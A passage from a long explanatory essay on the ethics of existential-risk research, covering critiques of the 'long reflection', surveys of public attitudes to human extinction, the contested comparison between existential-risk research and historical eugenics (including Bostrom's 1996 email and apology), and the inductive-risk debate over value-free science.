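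This is more modest than what Julian Huxley did in 1936, when he admitted that people's ideals might conflict and then described the society he favoured anyway. Ord leaves the question open for others to answer. Cremer and Kemp doubt that he can. Their objection is that the plan is circular:

1. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's potential.
2. To know which risks do that, we have to know what our potential is.
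3. Finding out what our potential is belongs to the long reflection.
4. The long reflection begins only after we have reached existential security.
5. So we would have to reduce existential risks, and confirm that we had done so, before knowing which risks they were.

The best reply is that the second step asks for too much. A woman who inherits a library in a language she can't read still knows that a fire would be a loss. Cremer and Kemp grant something like this when they say that an asteroid strike might eliminate many plausibly good futures at once. The philosopher William MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, develops the reply in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A teenager with no idea what to do in life can still tell that a good education will help. MacAskill suggests that societies likewise have "primary goods" that are useful whatever kind of future they want, an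 idea he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

The reply answers the circularity objection when the loss is indiscriminate, like a library fire, and extinction is the clearest case. It helps less when people must choose what to give up, as a library owner short of shelf space must choose which books to throw out. Even MacAskill's short list includes items that favor some views over others. A community that wants to live simply would welcome a low risk of catastrophe but might see ever-growing technological capability as the main threat to its way of life.

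Nobody can keep every option open, either. A world that permanently abolishes slavery has one fewer option, and hardly anyone would call that a loss of potential. Cremer and Kemp observe that the options worth keeping are presumably the morally valuable ones, which brings back the question of what is valuable that the plan was meant to postpone. Valuable options can also exclude each other. Some people want to settle the galaxy and others want to leave it wild. If one group sends out settlers, nobody can choose a wild galaxy later, but a ban strong enough to stop every such group might be very hard to lift.

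The long reflection would itself close some options for a long time. In a description quoted in *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, MacAskill imagined a pause of tens of millennia during which humanity would hold back from settling other stars. Hanson, in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, fears that people would grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Bostrom counts that kind of permanent halt as an existential catastrophe. Hanson is speculating about a society unlike any that has existed, but rules that require near-unanimity tend to protect the status quo.

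Defenders of reflection sometimes answer that it favours no particular values. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* describes reflection as a process for working out which values humanity wants, but says that its long-term benefit depends on making the process very hard to reverse. People who think moral truth comes from scripture or from their ancestors would have to live under an arrangement designed by people who think it comes from open-ended argument. *Reading List Preview* raises a similar worry, that reflective people may lose sympathy for those who still disagree with them when the reflection ends.

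### One delay, two verdicts

*Viatopia* asks whether to speed up AI to cure disease sooner or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful technology would prevent 10 million deaths a year but has a 2 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Delaying it by twenty years would give engineers time to halve that risk. For simplicity, assume everyone who would die because of the delay is already alive.

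The delay also reduces humanity's potential, because the universe is expanding and galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion of that potential for each year of delay.

| | Only people alive now count | Everyone who could ever live counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | 200 million lives | 200 million lives, plus 20 parts in five billion of the future |
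| Expected benefit | 80 million lives (1% of 8 billion) | About 1% of the whole future |
| Verdict | Go ahead now | Delay |

On the second view, the benefit is 2.5 million times the loss from receding galaxies. The 200 million deaths hardly affect the result either, because 1 per cent of 10¹⁶ future lives, a low estimate cited by Cremer and Kemp, is 100 trillion.

The two sides agree about every fact and still recommend opposite policies. The advice to "keep our options open" doesn't settle the matter, because 200 million people would die during a delay meant to preserve humanity's options. Different facts could bring the two sides to agree, however. If the technology would prevent only 3 million deaths a year, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths and both sides would support it. Someone who feared that the technology would change human nature might want the delay even if nobody's life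 were at risk. Hanson, who is wary of blocking big changes, would want concrete evidence of unusual danger before supporting a delay.

### Would reflection bring people together?

Ord's plan would be much less partisan if people who thought for long enough ended up with the same values. There is some hope of this, because people with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, many moral disputes are partly about facts, and attitudes to slavery and democracy have improved in much of the world.

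*Convergence and Compromise* accepts these points but doubts that they help much. People agree about health largely because it helps with almost any aim. As technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims more directly, those aims may diverge. A life designed for the most intense pleasure might be featureless bliss with few desires left to satisfy, which would look worthless to someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants. Social pressure can also produce agreement without much reflection. The essay cites the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, when its president reported a divine revelation. We should also expect to approve of how values have changed, because we grew up with the results.

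The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same destination, and whether anything does is the question at issue. The essay therefore considers both possibilities:

- If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, careful people may well discover them. But the truth might strike most people as strange or demanding, and they might refuse to act on it or prefer not to find out.
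- If there are no such truths, people's conclusions depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. One person may give up an intuition to get a simpler theory, while another gives up the theory.

The second half of this argument is more convincing. The history of eugenics supports it a little, since Muller and Penrose both rejected much of the movement's evidence but still held opposite views about whether anyone should try to breed better people. But they had decades rather than millennia to think, and no neutral referee.

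Other writers doubt that more time to think would be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online post, argues that human beings are themselves unsafe. Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue in *On the prospects of longtermism* that concern for the distant future is unlikely to become a lasting value unless "moral enhancement" makes people less partial to themselves and those near them. But someone would have to choose which dispositions count as enhanced, as the geneticists who signed the 1939 manifesto did when they proposed selecting for fellow-feeling.

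Forethought is more hopeful that people with different values will bargain than that they will come to agree. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works because the majority is easy to satisfy. Two groups that each want every galaxy have much less to trade, and someone who objects to what the minority does with its galaxies may refuse any deal. Bargaining also makes threats possible. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources.

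MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of these arguments. Like Webb's "deterioration", the percentage combines a forecast with a value judgment, so readers with other ideals could accept all his predictions and still calculate a different figure.

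### Naming only what to avoid

People who disagree about which future is best may still agree on which futures to avoid. Cremer and Kemp propose starting with the futures that most theories of value condemn, which would probably include extinction, a nuclear winter and a permanent tyranny, but not an end to technological progress. Forethought's work suggests adding futures in which people carry out threats to create things that others find terrible. Most of the moral views it considers imply that this would be a great loss, so Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent it, even if that requires some sacrifice.

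This approach needs the fewest contested assumptions. It resembles the start of Galton's zoo story, where the animals agree that health is better than sickness, before he adds civic usefulness. But people who agree on which disasters to avoid can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to avoid each one. For example, two people who both dread extinction and tyranny could disagree about a world government that makes extinction less likely and tyranny more likely. *Viatopia* raises a related objection to tackling the most urgent problems one by one, because a society facing many large problems at once needs some way to rank them.

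The approach also relies on a factual claim, that nearly everybody does reject these futures, and researchers have begun to test it for extinction.

### What surveys show

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. In the 2026 version, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, they report what people said when asked about humans going extinct in the next 100 years:

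| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first study | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, second study | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

A clear majority in each sample said that extinction would be bad, but nearly a third did not. The answer options also matter. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, offered 183 Americans only "bad" and "not bad", and 78 per cent chose "bad". Without a "neither" option, some people who would have picked it may have leaned towards "bad".

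People can think extinction is bad without making it their first concern. The typical American in Coleman and colleagues' research put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but people thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing extinction should become society's highest priority.

Schubert and colleagues also tested whether people think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that some people survive. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second difference implies that losing humanity's future is worse than losing most of the people now alive. Other groups answered altered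 versions of the question. The table gives the share who chose the second difference.

| Version | 1,251 British adults | 855 US adults | 196 Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | – |
| Participants read a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
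| Survival leads to a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

An advocate could use the top row to show that the public rejects the longtermist view of extinction, or the bottom row to show that the public shares it. But for the bottom row, the researchers told people that the future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". The 183 Americans in the earlier study expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The bottom row therefore shows what people would think if they accepted a very optimistic forecast, which most of them don't.

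One of the researchers concluded in the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) that ordinary people's views on this subject may be fairly unstable. But Coleman and colleagues found that reasoned arguments did little to change how much priority people gave to preventing extinction. Both can be true because people may be unsure how to compare two imaginary disasters and still have firm opinions about what governments should do first.

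There is less evidence about which future people would prefer. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey that asked 198 British people to choose between possible populations. When the choice was between 2 million people who live for 100 years and 64 million who live for 75 years, 69 per cent chose the smaller population, although the larger one would have 24 times as many years of life in total. If each year is equally good, their choice conflicts with ranking populations by total well-being. But when the longer lives lasted 200 years, support for the smaller population fell to 52 per cent. The sample was small, and the researchers had not published the study separately. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether an extra happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

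Concern for future generations in general is more common, but the share of people who express it depends on how surveys measure it. *Responsibility to future generations* found such concern in surveys from 34 countries, even when helping future people meant giving up benefits now. In additional European surveys from 1988 and 2008, the share ranged from 25 to 79 per cent. In one, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while in another people picked reasons from a checklist.

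Even a well-worded question about values may partly measure beliefs about facts. Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary* describes a scale from reducing present injustices to improving the long-term future. People's answers depended partly on whether they thought anyone could influence the distant future. The initial sample was small, so many estimates were imprecise. ORI's *The End of the World*, an American project with nationally representative surveys, began in May 2025 and calls the existing research "scanty".

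### Why a majority would not settle it

Even if a perfect survey found that 90 per cent of the world's people wanted the same future, it would not follow that this future was good, unless "good" means whatever most people want. Few people accept that definition when they are in the minority. Virginia's legislature passed its sterilisation law with only two votes against, but that support did not make the law right.

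A survey also leaves out many of those with the most at stake. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that oppressed groups have often won better treatment by protesting and organising, but that chickens can't do this, and people who never exist can't complain about not existing. Majorities may also carelessly ban something they have little interest in, even though a minority values it above everything else.

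Surveys are still useful because they can show an expert who writes about what "we" want that many people want something different. Cremer and Kemp reasonably say that experts need strong arguments before they dismiss what the public thinks. The same standard protects minorities. About 7 per cent of the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' studies said that human extinction would be good. The rest can easily outvote them, but showing that they are mistaken requires answering their reasons.

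## How close is the comparison between eugenics and existential-risk research?

Critics link eugenics to existential-risk research with two arguments, which they often conflate. The argument from descent is that the field inherited its ideas, and perhaps its attitudes, from the eugenics movement. The argument from structure is that experts in both fields make similar claims in similar ways, whatever their history. Either argument could succeed without the other. Researchers could inherit a warning from eugenics and still have excellent evidence for it, or repeat eugenicists' mistakes without ever having read their work.

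### From interwar eugenics to existential risk

Harper argued that existential-risk research descends from eugenics when reviewing *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan's history of how people came to realise that humanity could die out. The book discusses J. B. S. Haldane and other eugenicists, but Harper complained that the word "eugenics" never appears in its 424 pages. Harper traced the field's history from Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Julian Huxley to Nick Bostrom.

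In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who was a longtermist until about 2019, trace the values behind the attempt to build human-level AI to Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those trying to build such AI. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism (whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible).

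Some interwar eugenicists wrote about the survival of the species. The philosopher Anthony Ludovici claimed in 1926 that "the survival of human life in a desirable form" depended on eugenic mating, a phrase that would fit quite easily into Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk. But several of the other eugenicists Harper cites, including Fisher and Leonard Darwin, feared the collapse of civilisation rather than extinction. Harper also quotes a line in *Daedalus* about the fertility of "less desirable" people as Haldane's own opinion, although Haldane gave the line to a fictional student.

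Haldane's 1927 essay "The Last Judgment" is better evidence. In the account Bell and Taillandier give in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), humanity's descendants on Venus look back from 40 million years in the future. The search for new sources of energy had made the earth unstable, and most people ignored the danger while a small minority set out into space. This is very close to a modern warning about existential risk, but the danger comes from the use of energy and not from how many children the poor have.

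### Huxley's transhumanism

The most important link is Huxley, who had warned the Eugenics Society in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) reports that in February 1951 he sketched a new religion for the future and called it transhumanism. He lectured on it that year and published an essay about it in 1957. Huxley thought that natural selection had reached a dead end and that people now had to direct evolution themselves, so that the species could "transcend itself".

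Julian Huxley had not given up eugenics. Torres writes in *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a primer published by Truthdig, that he was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Dunér finds that he still wanted to discourage people he considered genetically inferior from having children. Krementsov quotes a 1962 passage in which Huxley asked what "conscious and purposeful efforts" might achieve in a couple of million years, so he was already thinking on the timescale that longtermists use.

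The path from Huxley to present-day transhumanists is less direct. Dunér finds they seldom mention him, and thinks much the same movement might have arisen if he had never coined the word "transhumanism". Huxley cared about the species as a whole and liked the idea of planning by a scientific elite. The Californian transhumanists of the late 1980s and 1990s wanted longer and better lives for themselves, and many were libertarians who distrusted planning of any kind. Some also hoped to live as software, which Huxley never imagined.

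Not every transhumanist supported individual choice, however. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist whom later transhumanists admired, thought it "primitive" to leave decisions about reproduction to individuals. In 1973 he proposed a World Child Center, sponsored by the United Nations, to raise the quality of newborn children and reduce their number.

Dunér also gives an example of continuity. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested that parents who used artificial insemination to choose a child's heredity would feel a deeper bond with the child. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. Dunér uses the historian Nathaniel Comfort's term "eugenic impulse" for what persists, the wish to relieve suffering and to perfect people. But she thinks that many users of modern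 medicine share this impulse, in which case it can't count against transhumanists in particular.

Bostrom has clear ties to transhumanism. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and, from 2005 to 2024, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied both existential risk and the ethics of human enhancement. In his 2002 definition, he counted a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as an existential catastrophe. But the rest of the field has other origins. Torres's own history of it, written with Beard, traces the first sustained scientific concern about human extinction to nuclear weapons.

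### What Bostrom wrote about "dysgenic" pressures

Torres relies heavily on a short passage in Bostrom's 2002 essay, which lists "dysgenic" pressures among the possible causes of a "crunch". The passage makes six points:

1. An advanced society may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people.
2. In some places, people with greater intellectual achievements currently seem to have fewer children.
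3. If this continued for a very long time, humans might become a "less brainy but more fertile species".
4. However, IQ scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, though nobody has settled whether real ability rose with them.
5. Genetic engineering will soon let parents choose genes linked to intelligence, health and long life.
6. In any case, human evolution is so slow that other developments will have made the issue "moot".

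In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), Torres quotes the sentences about fertility and the less brainy species but not the ones about rising IQ scores or Bostrom's conclusion. Much later, Torres mentions in passing that Bostrom, too, thought the process was slow. A reader who relied on the article would probably think Bostrom was warning about the process, but he was explaining why he saw no need for alarm.

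Torres also suspects a racial meaning in the words "in some places". Bostrom's passage does not mention race, and the words could just as well refer to countries where graduates have small families. Torres has a better case against a 2017 chapter in which Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which contains the complaint that more reassuring studies had left out nonwhite people. Those papers were poor evidence for a claim about the present, though citing them does not mean that Bostrom and Sandberg agreed with everything in them.

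Bostrom rejected the eugenicists' forecast because the process was too slow. Lionel Penrose had objected that nobody was entitled to decide which inherited traits were desirable, but Bostrom did not make that objection. His inverted commas around "dysgenic" suggest some discomfort with the word, but he still treated the loss of intellectual talent as a loss for humanity. In this passage he therefore shared part of the eugenicists' value judgment but not their alarm, and he did not propose any control over who has children.

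When Bostrom (2009) discussed fertility again, he was concerned with the number of people. His example was the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control. He wrote that if living conditions never changed, evolution would favour such groups and population would eventually outgrow the food supply, as the economist Thomas Malthus had feared.

### The 1996 email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, posted a message to an email list popular with transhumanists. Torres found the message and published part of it. Bostrom wrote that black people are "more stupid than whites" and that he thought this sentence was true. He said he meant only a difference in average IQ, added that he might be wrong about the facts, and denied disliking black people. He also said that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and illustrated this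 with a racial slur. He was trying to use "stupid" as a neutral term of measurement, much as eugenicists had used "defective", and he treated objections as a problem of presentation.

Bostrom wrote *Apology for an Old Email* in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archives. He called the message disgusting and said it did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". He condemned the unequal access to education, nutrition and health care that can cause differences in cognitive ability. He left it to people with more knowledge to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but that he favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

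Many readers were not satisfied with Bostrom's apology. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, thought he was mainly trying to limit the damage. Torres objected that Bostrom had not withdrawn the claim about race and intelligence. This objection is largely fair, because Bostrom disowned the email as a whole but declined to say whether its central factual claim was false. Oxford University investigated and told him in August of that year that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

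The email is good evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write about race in 1996, and it gives readers a reason to look carefully at what he has since written about intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of his work. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, pointed out that the email does not appear to mention eugenics.

### What can ancestry show?

A claim's origin does not make it false, as Hermann Muller's discovery about radiation shows. But its origin matters when the evidence comes from a bad source, as it did when Reginald Punnett and Fisher relied on Henry Goddard's work.

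Most estimates of existential risk do not depend on eugenics. Bostrom's 2002 essay reports that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the earth about once every 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. An object would probably have to be several kilometres wide to cause human extinction. Astronomers and geologists can check the impact rate without knowing anything about Huxley. The idea in Bostrom's work with the clearest eugenic ancestry is that humanity ought to become something better than human. The argument from descent is therefore a better reason to examine the field's value judgments than to doubt its estimates.

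Many researchers don't share those value judgments. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies to Torres that it is not unusual for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Members of the supposed bundle also disagree sharply with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI will be responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan grants that the label draws attention to assumptions the two men share, such as that our descendants should spread to other stars. But a researcher can study extinction without that assumption. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, uses "existential risk" only for scenarios related to extinction, so its definition doesn't depend on any view about posthumans.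 Cremer and Kemp were working in the field when they criticised its transhumanism.

Torres answers such assurances in Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, which traces the idea from Plato to Bostrom and observes that each new version comes with a promise that it won't be like the last. Japan, for example, adopted a eugenics law in 1948, after the Nazi atrocities, and sterilised more than 16,500 people against their will before repealing it in 1996. That is a good reason not to take such promises on trust. But Torres uses "eugenics" for Plato's rigged marriage lottery, Japan's forced sterilisations and a parent's free choice of an embryo, so calling something eugenics does not show that it is wrong.

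Harper draws a more cautious lesson. He does not think that existential-risk researchers are villains, and he calls Torres's accusation that Bostrom's philosophy has the makings of a genocide "rather hyperbolic". He argues that Haldane and Huxley also meant well. Huxley opposed the Nazis' racial theories. Yet at a postwar meeting about nuclear weapons in Madison Square Garden, he cheerfully told some 18,000 people that a few hundred atomic bombs might usefully melt the polar ice and make the climate more pleasant. This is a warning about confident experts with plans for the whole world, and it would apply to existential-risk researchers even if Huxley had no influence on them.

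### Comparing the two feature by feature

| | Eugenics | Existential-risk research | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the threat? | Poor, disabled and foreign people, and their children | Asteroids, diseases, weapons and new technology; occasionally a political or religious movement | Mostly not |
| Who bears the cost of acting? | Mainly the people called a threat | Taxpayers, companies and people who wait longer for new technology; everyone, if governments add mass surveillance | Mostly not |
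| Can anyone test the forecast? | Yes, within a generation | Only in part | No; extinction is harder to test |
| Do the experts agree? | Nearly all early American geneticists did; British ones were divided | They disagree about the dangers and remedies but often share assumptions | Partly |
| Who pays for the research? | Rich donors and their foundations | Rich donors and their foundations, many with fortunes from technology | Yes |
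| Who defines the good future? | Educated professionals who admired their own qualities | Often a small group of academics, though some name only what to avoid | Partly |

The biggest difference is in the first row. Human extinction would kill everyone, including the people who warn about it, and nobody has to rank human beings to want to prevent it. Eugenicists said that certain people were the danger, so their remedy was to have fewer of those people. But even when a danger threatens everyone, some people may be better protected than others. If a few thousand rich people survived a catastrophe in private shelters and their descendants repopulated the earth, humanity would have avoided extinction even though everyone left outside had died.

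Bostrom's 2002 essay sometimes treats people as a threat because of what they believe. The clearest example is a religious or ecological movement that stops technological progress. Bell and Taillandier also quote a passage in which he wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual prohibition on "violating national sovereignty". Buchanan found the same kind of emergency exception in eugenicists' reasoning. Such an exception is easier to defend when the emergency is real, but people have to decide whether it is real before they know how the forecast turns out.

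The burdens imposed by eugenics and existential-risk research are harder to compare. Torres fears that longtermists will neglect or harm people alive today for the sake of enormous numbers of people who may never exist. Brennan replies that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people, and that policies against climate change also ask living people to make sacrifices for those not yet born. Brennan adds that Torres's own proposal to slow or halt technological innovation could lead to deaths, since many disabled people depend on technology to survive. These replies are reasonable about what longtermists have done so far, but they don't rule out a future policy that places most of the burden on people with little say in it, as sterilisation did.

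Forecasts in existential-risk research are harder to test than those in eugenics. Raymond Cattell forecast that intelligence would fall, checked thirteen years later, and found that he had been wrong. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. Our survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bostrom points out that even if life died out early on nearly every planet like ours, any surviving observers would still find that life on their own planet had survived. Researchers can test parts of their forecasts, such as how often large asteroids hit the earth or how fast a virus spreads, but they usually have to rely on judgment to estimate whether a disaster that kills many people would kill everyone.

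Agreement among experts is also less informative if they all had the same teachers. Aylward and colleagues found that British geneticists' opinions of eugenics depended partly on where they had studied. At Cambridge, where Fisher was a student, the leading geneticists taught that heredity was close to destiny. Punnett wrote in his textbook that "education is to man what manure is to the pea", since it improves the individual but not the offspring. Haldane and Huxley studied at Oxford, where lecturers taught that every visible trait depends on both heredity and environment. The two men later criticised eugenicists for neglecting the environment. Much early research on existential risk likewise came from a few institutes whose staff knew one another, so any agreement among them was weaker evidence than agreement among many independent experts.

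The closest similarity is in funding. Mary Harriman's railway fortune paid for the Eugenics Record Office. According to Harper, Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype, co-founded two institutes that study existential risk, and Elon Musk gave each of them millions. Harper also says that Open Philanthropy, which spends a Facebook co-founder's fortune, pledged more than $15 million to Bostrom's institute. Bell and Taillandier put investment in AI safety at more than $300 million since 2015. Rich donors can fund good research that governments neglect, but they also choose which questions researchers ask.

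### Claims of genetic decline, chosen embryos and birth rates

The comparison with eugenics is much closer when the supposed problem is which people have children, as it was for eugenicists. Aylward and colleagues think geneticists' professional bodies have a responsibility to combat a "contemporary revival" of eugenics.

Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists, has argued that "dysgenics is real". In a passage that Torres quotes, he reasons that people with more education have fewer children and have, on average, "higher genetic intelligence levels", so the population's genetic intelligence must be falling. Fisher made the same argument using social class instead of university degrees. Several recent genetic studies found small effects in this direction, which gives the argument some support. But Swedish men who scored higher on army tests went on to have more children,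 so common sense doesn't show that the decline has to be happening, though Alexander thinks it does. He also expects the decline to be too slow to be "apocalyptic", which leaves little reason to act on it.

Torres treats almost any mention of the subject as a bad sign, which can be unfair. In 2019 Yudkowsky worried on Twitter that IQ scores were falling in Norway, but he noted that the fall appeared within families, so neither immigration nor "dysgenic reproduction" could explain it. His reasoning was sound, because if younger brothers score lower than older brothers with the same parents, a change in which people have children can't be the cause. The same reasoning might have helped Cattell avoid mistakes in 1937.

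Another of Torres's examples is more troubling. In 2012 somebody asked Yudkowsky, hypothetically, how he would design a eugenics programme if he had to. His suggestions included a tax or benefit for parents based on how much their child would probably cost society or contribute to it. The scheme would not forbid anyone to have children, but officials would have to put a price on each child's expected worth, which is the judgment Harry Laughlin made with the phrase "socially inadequate".

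Embryo selection leaves the choice to parents. In a 2014 paper that Torres describes, Bostrom considered selecting the embryos with the best genetic scores for intelligence, using stem cells to create new embryos from them, and repeating the process ten times. The paper's estimate of the possible gain was up to 130 IQ points, or almost nine standard deviations. That is far beyond what any IQ test can measure, so nobody knows whether the small effects that individual genes have in ordinary people would keep adding up that far.

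Parents who choose an embryo do not stop anyone else from having children, which is an important difference from sterilisation. But somebody still has to decide which embryos are better. Bell and Taillandier report that Bostrom rejected both a free market in enhancement and eugenic planning by the state. He wanted governments to subsidise beneficial enhancements and ban harmful ones. To do this, a government would need an official list of good and bad traits, and parents' choices would then depend partly on the government's ideal of what people should be like. Most people would accept a subsidy for avoiding a fatal childhood disease, but subsidies for height or obedience would be much more contentious.

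People can argue for higher birth rates without ranking anyone. A government that fears having too few workers to support its pensioners can offer every family the same payment, and it has no reason to prefer a surgeon's baby to a cleaner's. A total utilitarian who regrets the move to small families wants more happy people of any sort. These arguments may be wrong, but they are not eugenic. They become eugenic when their supporters mainly want more children from graduates, from one ethnic group or from people like themselves, as Fisher did with his family allowances.

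### Warnings about AI

People who warn that AI could escape human control say that the danger comes from machines and the companies that build them, and that it threatens everybody. In that respect they have little in common with eugenicists. But rich donors have paid for much of the research on existential risk. Eugenicists influenced policy debates, and Bell and Taillandier find that the ideas behind this research have also partly shaped debates about how to avert global risks from AI.

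Eugenics does not show, though, that alarmed experts usually exaggerate. It is a single case, and people study it partly because so many of its experts were wrong. Torres traces longtermists' ideas to eugenics but, according to Brennan, still supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, people will worry more about AI than about climate change if they think AI might wipe out humanity within thirty years, and more about climate change if they don't. Most of those who fear AI expect extremely powerful systems long before 2100. People have to examine the evidence about AI to find out whether this is right, because they can't learn it from the history of eugenics.

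## How should experts handle the value judgments in their risk claims?

A virologist with good evidence of a danger still has to decide whether that evidence is strong enough to justify a public warning, and she can't determine by experiment how strong it needs to be. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can make such decisions without relying on moral values.

### The value-free ideal

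According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. The philosopher Heather Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007) that the ideal's supporters accept that values may influence which projects scientists choose, what they may do to human subjects and how people use the results. They want to keep values out only when scientists collect and interpret data and draw conclusions.

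*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) gives two reasons for keeping experts' values out of their findings. In a democracy, elected institutions should set collective goals, and they lose some of that power if a handful of experts build their own goals into the findings. Individuals also need facts that aren't "soaked with moral assumptions" to run their own lives. Eugenics supports both points. A legislator who read that half of all paupers were feeble-minded also adopted the investigators' opinion of paupers.

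### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison should demand far more evidence than one checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

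Rudner's gravest example was the first atomic bomb. He wondered how sure its builders had needed to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they had settled on that level of certainty, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

Douglas shows that value judgments can enter a study as early as when scientists classify their data. In an experiment published in 1978, scientists gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and compared them with an unexposed group. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous could contribute to needless regulation, while calling it healthy could expose people to a poison. One of the later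 reviews, sponsored by industry, made dioxin look less dangerous and helped to weaken water standards in Maine.

Douglas argues that scientists, like drivers, have a duty to consider the harm their mistakes could do. She says they would be exempt only if knowledge mattered more than everything else or if somebody else could supervise all their choices, and she rejects both possibilities.

As Alexandrova explains, Douglas thinks that once scientists have chosen a question and a method, their values may affect how much evidence they demand but may not replace evidence. Goddard broke that rule when he explained away the Kallikak children who turned out normal.

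### Can experts just report their uncertainty?

Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments by reporting a probability and letting officials decide what to do about it, because a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence was good enough. Douglas adds that some sources of error are hard to include in the probability. Researchers who study causes of death, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, but nobody knows the error rates well enough to include them in the calculations.

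Betz answers that scientists can always make a weaker claim. If they aren't sure of 3 per cent, they can give a range. If they aren't sure of the range, they can list the outcomes they can't rule out or, if necessary, admit that they don't know. At some point the claim becomes as certain as "coal burns", and nobody worries about inductive risk when saying that. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to quantities for which they can give a full range of probabilities, and recommends a different kind of statement for each.

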